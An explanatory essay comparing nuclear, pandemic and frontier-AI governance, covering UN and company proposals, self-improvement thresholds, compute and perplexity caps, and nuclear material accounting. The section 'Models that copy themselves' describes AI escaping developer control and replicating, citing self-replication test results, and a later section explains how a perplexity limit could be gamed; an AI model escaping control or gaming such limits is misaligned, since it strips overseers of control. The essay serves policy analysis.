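# Nuclear, Pandemic and AI Risk: Which Features and Governance Tools Carry Over

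## What is being compared: nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI

Researchers, company heads and governments often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons and pandemics. All three could do harm on a very large scale, and all three are linked to science that has peaceful uses. Nuclear physics also provides electricity, the study of viruses leads to vaccines, and an AI model that helps chemists may also help someone make a poison. People who want rules for AI use the comparison to learn what they can borrow from the rules states have been building for nuclear material since the 1950s and for dangerous biological research since the 1970s. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether a borrowed rule works depends largely on what someone physically needs to make the dangerous thing and what can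 physically happen to it afterwards.

### What each of them needs

The simplest nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split further nuclei. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain this chain reaction, and nobody can build a bomb without it. Less than one per cent of mined uranium is uranium-235, so a state that wants a uranium bomb has to raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must then be separated from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, put weapon-grade uranium at above 90 per cent enrichment. They add that these materials have distinctive signatures, so inspectors can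 find tiny traces and expose secret work.

A pandemic needs a pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) that passes easily from person to person, and many deadly pathogens do not. Anthrax kills people who breathe in its spores, but the sick hardly ever infect anyone else, so an anthrax attack harms few people beyond those the spores reach. Every person infected with a contagious virus makes more of it, so producing more doesn't require a factory. Most pandemics began when an animal virus crossed into people. Laboratories can also lose control of a pathogen. In 1978, smallpox escaped from a laboratory at Birmingham's medical school and killed a photographer who worked in the building, though it spread no further than her mother. Someone could also release a pathogen on purpose. The disease may look the same in all three cases, which is partly why scientists still dispute the origin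 of COVID-19.

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. In training, a computer gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on tasks and on ratings of its answers. This requires data, skilled staff and compute, a term that covers both the computing work and the chips that do it. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The trained model is stored as a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, using far fewer chips than training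 took. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

So the three differ in how they multiply. Two bombs need twice the fissile material of one. A virus multiplies in the people it infects. A model costs a great deal to make once and almost nothing to copy, which puts AI nearer to the bomb until training ends and nearer to the pathogen from then on. (The likeness is loose in both directions. A copied model still needs chips to run on, and a virus needs no one to copy it.)

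The routes to harm also differ. Nuclear arms control deals mainly with what states decide to do. According to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), governments worry both about deliberate misuse of AI, such as a state ordering an AI system to design new biological weapons, and about AI systems escaping human control without anyone intending it. In that respect AI is closer to pathogens, which have always raised concerns about both accidents and deliberate use.

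### From an "IAEA for AI" to a UN framework

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted peaceful nuclear technology since 1957, and its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to military use. The idea of copying it for AI gained wide attention in May 2023, when three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The possibility of tracking compute and energy use gave them some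 hope that the scheme could work. Companies could start voluntarily and individual countries could follow, while projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The essay names both nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies with risks of this kind, but it offers an existing institution as a model only for nuclear energy.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the proposal three weeks later, according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). That July, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and offered the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models. The last of these assesses research but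 does not carry out inspections. He also gave reasons to expect difficulty: powerful models were already available to the public, private firms led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could move around the world leaving very little trace.

The advisory board he announced in that speech did not recommend an agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the United Nations published in September 2024. The board had so far heard no convincing case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and it found little support among member states for an expensive new organisation. It proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat instead. It also contrasted AI with nuclear energy, which involves well-defined processes and specific materials, largely under state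 control, whereas "AI" is a loose term for something that spans industries and countries. The board wrote that AI weapons are likely to be less expensive to build and easier to hide than nuclear weapons.

That last contrast fits the misuse of a finished model much better than the training of a new frontier model, which is expensive and takes a great many chips. The board thought states might still reconsider if they faced the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if signs of superintelligence appeared. It also advised asking which functions AI governance needs rather than looking for the best institution to copy.

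In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said the world may need something like the IAEA, this time stressing an ability to respond quickly to changing circumstances (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*). The UN meanwhile set up lighter arrangements. In July 2026 it opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and on the same day its new scientific panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

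By September verification had become central to the discussion. Some AI developers were talking of slowing down, and Guterres replied that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A few days later OpenAI asked the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and the next day Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for common safety standards (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

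On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the proposed contents as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise take part. The list includes no agency, inspectors or penalties. A day later, Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned trust because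 governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In 2023 he had used the nuclear comparison to argue for a particular institution, but he now used it to argue for accountability in general.

### What researchers have made of the comparison

The academic literature has grown alongside the diplomacy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or rules. She searched two large citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language texts that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "Atoms for Peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she chose. She included works that aimed mainly to give insight into AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She left out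 texts that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendation about AI.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- Early development of a transformative technology. These studies go back to the years around 1945, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal, the Baruch Plan, and one work in the review concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.
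- International security and strategy, including deterrence and racing. Scholars here mostly agree that "arms race" is the wrong name for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.
- International institutions and agreements. The "IAEA for AI" belongs here, and so does most of the worry about verification.
- Domestic safety regulation, with nuclear power as the usual model. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

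Her main finding is that an analogy can be useful where the two fields differ. It can supply concepts. Mutual assured destruction, for example, was reworked into a theory of rival states sabotaging each other's AI projects. An analogy can also help identify likely problems, since proposals modelled on the Baruch Plan may fail for the same reasons the plan did. Finally, it can make drastic options possible to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered giving an international body control of atomic energy.

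This seems right, though her selection rules favour that conclusion. A search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly find authors who believe there are lessons to draw. Her search terms were also nuclear ones, so the review cannot show how well the biological comparison would work. Warnings and concepts fall well short of working rules, since someone drafting an AI treaty also needs to know whether inspections would find anything.

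Views on that narrower question fall into roughly three camps. OpenAI's 2023 essay uses the nuclear rules as a template, and so does Wasil, though with reservations about enforcement; McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, would borrow Cold War ideas such as strategic stability and reciprocal risk reduction. The UN board's report points to a biological template, the 1975 limits on gene-splicing, under which scientists matched an experiment's containment to its estimated risk and in effect ruled some experiments out. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model and look instead to drug regulators and the climate panel. The camps overlap, since Afina and Lewis also think controls on human gene editing are worth studying.

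### Five features and a test

Much of the disagreement is about whole regimes, and a regime is a bundle of tools that may not stand or fall together. It is easier to test one tool at a time against the features that make it work. Five matter most, and each can be put as a question with the answer yes, no or partly:

1. Detectable materials: does making the dangerous thing require materials or equipment that an outsider can find and count?
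2. Spread of dual-use know-how: does knowledge that serves both good and harmful ends stay hard to acquire, even after the basic principles are public?
3. Attribution: after an attack, a release or an accident, can investigators establish who is responsible?
4. Thresholds: is there a measurable point at which the danger begins or jumps, so that a rule can attach to it?
5. Feasible verification: can one party check that another is keeping an agreement, by means that both will tolerate?

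The test is to identify the feature a tool depends on, then ask whether AI has that feature or a substitute that would serve the same purpose. If so, the tool carries over.

Afina and Lewis argue that IAEA-style inspection would fail for AI because AI is intangible and inspectors need something to detect. That is correct for a file of weights, but inspectors aim to catch the making of a weapon, and any indispensable, countable ingredient might serve that purpose. Many authors in Hatz's review propose advanced chips. Hatz reports that even supporters of this idea concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Tentatively, then, inspection carries over in part, but how well anyone can count chips remains an open question.

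Pathogens are a useful comparison for AI. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample, so for half a century governments have had to regulate biological weapons without much detectable material. If AI also turns out to lack detectable material, policymakers can study what governments tried with pathogens and how well it worked.

A tool carries over if it would work for AI, assuming governments agreed to use it, but the test does not cover political will. Wasil gives the example of Syria. In 2021, international inspectors found Syria in breach of the ban on chemical weapons. The inspection worked, but Russia's support for Syria then blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

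## Where danger begins: chain reactions, epidemics and self-improving AI

A rule is easiest to write when the danger starts at a definite point. Chain reactions and epidemics both have such a point, and the same arithmetic determines it in both cases.

Physicists describe a nuclear chain reaction with the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Epidemiologists describe the spread of an infection with the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If an outbreak starts with N cases, generation n brings N × Rⁿ new cases.

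Suppose N is 100. If R is 0.9, the next three generations have 90, 81 and 73 cases, and the total, including the first 100, approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 as the outbreak dies out. If R is 1.1, they have 110, 121 and 133 cases, and about 11,700 people fall ill in the fiftieth generation alone. The only difference is that every five patients in the second outbreak cause one extra infection. The same arithmetic applies to neutrons, but a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second in a bomb, compared with about three days in an influenza outbreak.

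Both numbers depend on conditions as well as on the uranium or the virus. A bigger piece of uranium has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes and k rises. The mass at which k reaches 1 is the critical mass, roughly 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium and less if explosives compress it. Reactor operators hold k at 1 with rods that absorb neutrons. Similarly, vaccination lowers R without changing the virus. If each measles patient would infect 15 people in a population with no immunity, R falls below 1 once more than 14 in 15 people are immune. The threshold is also little help in predicting where growth ends. Growth stops in a bomb because the explosion blows the uranium apart and pushes k back below 1, and in an epidemic because the virus runs short of people to infect.

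### AI that does AI research

AI would have a similar threshold if each improvement in AI made the next one come faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The relevant number is r, the returns to research, which measures how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. But they make the easier discoveries first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers doing that work, the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

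| r | Work for the next doubling, relative to the last | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 |

At r = 1, the harder problems and the larger workforce cancel out, and progress keeps a steady pace. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. That can't happen, so some limit must slow progress first, as happens with growth in a bomb or an epidemic.

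Unlike k and R, r can be below 1 without the process dying out. An outbreak with R at 0.9 ends by itself, but AI research with r at 0.9 continues, more and more slowly, and could still produce something dangerous. The threshold r = 1 separates acceleration from slowdown, so a value below it does not guarantee safety.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated r at about 1.2 but treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. That range is too wide to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

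The main objection to this picture is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so doubling labour alone multiplies research output by only 1.4 (the square root of 2). On that assumption, if r was measured in years when developers added staff and chips together, it would have to exceed 2, not 1, before progress accelerated. The objection is weaker if AI researchers choose better experiments or run them on fewer chips, and more efficient software does reduce the compute that many experiments need.

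Until recently, this debate was mostly about theoretical models. Then METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

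These numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding most relevant to the compute objection.

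Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates how much extra research labour a doubled pace implies. Part of overall progress comes from growth in training compute, which did not speed up, so software had to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, which raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. If Cotra is right, AI already contributes a great deal to research. But her figures also indicate a large bottleneck, since a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace, and AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain it.

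The table above also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure of how much AI does in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so the steep rise is probably more informative than the exact level.

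In November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's findings to update its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret the findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

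One of their methods assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, and it still reaches the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. The forecast therefore does not depend on r being above 1, though r would determine how fast progress is afterwards. The forecast does rely heavily on METR's report, which they call their single biggest source, so it does not independently confirm METR's result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts much of the argument but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also points out that self-improvement has no single starting moment, though he thinks it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun.

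### Models that copy themselves

A model that escaped its developer's control and set up copies of itself on other machines would resemble an epidemic more closely. Its R would be the average number of new working copies that each copy creates before someone shuts it down. If a copy survives ten days and needs twenty days to establish another, R is 0.5 and the population dies out. If it needs eight days, R is 1.25 and the population grows.

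The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the abilities involved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent for the best models of 2023 to about 60 per cent for those of 2025. The tests covered separate steps under simplified conditions, and the institute thought the models of the time were unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world. Developers have since released much stronger models, so that judgement is not very reassuring now.

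A success rate alone does not determine R, which also depends on the defenders. Cloud companies that check their customers make it harder for a copy to obtain a machine, and faster detection shortens the time it runs. A model with a trillion weights will not run on an ordinary laptop, so it has far fewer possible hosts than a respiratory virus. (Smaller models can run on more machines but are less capable.) The threshold at R = 1 applies to AI just as it does to measles. But while a physicist can calculate k before anyone assembles the metal, epidemiologists usually estimate R from an outbreak already under way, and the same would probably be true of escaped AI.

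### Lines in nature and lines in law

Most nuclear rules refer to numbers that inspectors can check rather than to k. The best known is 20 per cent, the share of uranium-235 at which the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched. The critical mass grows steadily as enrichment falls, with no jump at 20 per cent, and a weapon becomes impractically large well below that figure.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to the 90 per cent or so that weapons designers prefer is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20 per cent, the plant has to remove 965 of the other atoms, leaving 35 in total. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 27 more. The standard formula for enrichment work, assuming 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste, gives a similar result. For the same amount of uranium-235, two-thirds of the work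 is done at 5 per cent enrichment and almost nine-tenths at 20 per cent. This is why Iran's stock of uranium at 60 per cent caused so much alarm. The IAEA also has a threshold for amounts, the significant quantity, which is its estimate of roughly how much material could make one bomb.

The 20 per cent enrichment threshold is a legal choice, but it is based on physics that does not change, so uranium enriched to 19 per cent will be no closer to a bomb in 2050 than it is today.

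Lawmakers have based their main AI thresholds on training compute, which they count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and also counts later rounds of training. Compute is useful as a legal measure because developers can estimate it before training, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability.

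But the same amount of compute can train increasingly capable models. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given set of abilities to a third each year. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year is above the European threshold. Next year, an equally capable model would need about 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall below it. Developers are also spending more on training, so a fixed threshold will come to include models that are no longer considered advanced.

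Compute has also become a worse guide to ability in any given year. When officials drafted the European law, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as training models to reason, and on distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Training a distilled model may take little compute even though training its teacher took an enormous amount. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw early on that these changes would weaken laws that assume more advanced AI will come from larger pretraining runs. He also cited growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, but later developments have contradicted this.

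Legislatures can revise a numerical threshold, but a rule can also draw the line at the feared process itself, as Anthropic's safety policy does. According to Cotra, the company must treat progress as dramatically accelerated if capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors it might meet that threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A government inspector will struggle to enforce such a line if even people with extensive access to a company's data can say only that it has plausibly been crossed.

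### Is AI's strategic value continuous?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a threshold at all. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear weapons are peculiar because their strategic value is binary. A state either has them or it doesn't, and even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They see AI as more like engines or electricity, whose value depends on how well they work, and merely having AI sets no one apart when everyone has some. On this view, AI has no line that a non-proliferation regime could keep states from crossing.

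That description fits AI as most governments and firms use it. It is also compatible with the self-improvement argument, because it concerns how strategic value rises with capability, while the self-improvement argument concerns how capability rises with time. Two developers might be a year apart and progressing at the same rate. If the leader's own models then double its pace, its lead will be worth two years of ordinary progress after one year and three after two. The leader's capability rises continuously throughout, yet the follower ends up much further behind. With r above 1, the gap would widen even faster.

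Horowitz and Kahn partly concede this, allowing that superintelligence might add a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and they note that AI has strategic value well before it reaches superintelligence. They wrote in June 2025, before METR's investigation, which makes the exception harder to dismiss but does not show that r exceeds 1 or that any lead would last.

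In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the nuclear half of the common argument that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She argues that most proliferation crises were about where the line was. States set their thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

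The 20 per cent enrichment line supports her point, since it is a convention rather than a physical threshold. But the negotiators could all measure uranium's properties, which would not change after they signed. Negotiators of an AI agreement could also settle on an imperfect line, but they would first need a quantity that rises with the danger and that every side can measure.

### A cap on perplexity

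In November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a quantity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower scores are better. If the model always gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it always gives one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

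In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress and published the company's own results, even though this helped competitors. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

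Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree on limits set by perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

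Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broadened the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman had proposed an international agency with a threshold of capability or compute in 2023, and they now had a possible way to measure capability.

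Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In epidemic terms, the 14-day wait lengthens each generation but does not change the multiplication factor.

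Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool but a much weaker basis for a limit. He argued that loss misses a large part of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers and actions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that this stage poses its own alignment problems and reports Anthropic's worry that developers would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

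Perplexity can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity cap set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them.

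Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year. If the ratio held for closed models too, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers reliably, and a real cap would give developers reason to put much more effort into later stages than these models received.

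Developers could game a limit on perplexity by training a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model can be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect subtler tricks, so they want competent auditors to read the training methods and data. Perplexity can also mislead when no one is gaming it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is.

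Comparing models from different companies looks like a smaller problem. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. This would put them closer to any fixed limit than equally good OpenAI models. But researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set.

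They still support the proposal because a flawed standard can improve once it exists. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better methods under the cap without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods, though compliance would be much harder to check than a test score.

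Perplexity tracks pretraining progress better than compute does, because it reflects efficiency gains that compute doesn't measure. But no one has identified a perplexity value at which danger begins, and Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress.

Thresholds carry over to AI only in part. Self-improving or self-copying AI may well have a real threshold, but nobody can yet measure r or R well enough to base a rule on it. Regulators can measure thresholds set in compute or perplexity, but they need to reset them regularly because the same number allows more capability every year.

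## Nuclear material accounting and the counting of AI chips

A limit on plutonium or FLOP is only useful if someone can check the amount. For nuclear material, a state declares what it holds, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. Several proposals would have inspectors audit AI chips in the same way. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which inspectors can count, whereas nobody can count the copies of a file.

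### Safeguards at a declared site

Before any nuclear material arrives at a plant, the state sends the IAEA the plant's design. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches it. The state and the IAEA then divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. A reactor usually forms one area, while a large fuel factory may have several.

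The operator records each receipt and shipment in its books. About once a year it also takes a physical inventory, measuring all the material in the area, and the IAEA receives an itemised list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) says this list includes the material's type, quantity, location and form, and any changes since the last list.

Inspectors then compare the list with the material itself. Their method depends on whether the material comes as items or in bulk, a distinction made in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). At most reactors it comes as items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, that inspectors can identify one by one. They count the items and measure radiation from some of them, in case an operator has swapped a few for dummies. Other plants handle material in bulk, as a liquid, gas or powder, so inspectors have to measure as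 well as count. At an enrichment plant, they can do this without knowing much about the centrifuges. They weigh the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, measure the enrichment from outside and take samples, according to the blog post *NPT safeguards fundamentals*.

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal breaks visibly if someone opens the container, though it won't stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing odd, inspectors can trust their last measurement instead of repeating it.

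Finally, they work out the balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Receipts here include anything the plant produces, and shipments include waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 370 kg. According to its records it should have 400 kg, so 30 kg is unaccounted for. If the material is handled as separate items, this difference should be exactly zero, and anything else means a missing item or a mistake in the records. In a plant that handles material in bulk, the difference is almost never zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, where operators mostly have to estimate it.

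### How much can go missing

Whether 30 kg matters depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA's significant quantity allows for manufacturing losses and is not the same as a critical mass. Inspectors also have a time goal, based on how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual goal for detecting a loss |
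|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Based on the first two rows, a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could turn it into finished parts almost three weeks before the next one. The goals make diversion risky for the state, but they don't guarantee a warning in time.

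The problem is worse at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 30 kg in the example above is well within that error, though it could make almost four bombs. An inspector also has to see a loss considerably bigger than the error before raising an alarm. If the 1 per cent is one standard deviation, and the IAEA wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss it can reliably detect is about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or roughly 260 kg (33 significant quantities).

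More frequent balances help against a sudden theft. The plant handles about 670 kg in a month, so on the same assumptions inspectors could detect a loss of 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Monthly balances help less against what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, in which a state takes a little every month. If the error is systematic, for example because a scale always reads slightly high, it adds up, and the uncertainty over the year is again 80 kg.

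Japan had this difficulty at its Tokai reprocessing plant. In 2003 it disclosed that the plant had yielded about 200 kg less plutonium over some 25 years than calculated. The likely explanation is that the calculations were wrong and some plutonium was lost to waste. Nobody has shown that any was diverted, but the accounting records alone could not rule it out. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that monitor the tanks continuously.

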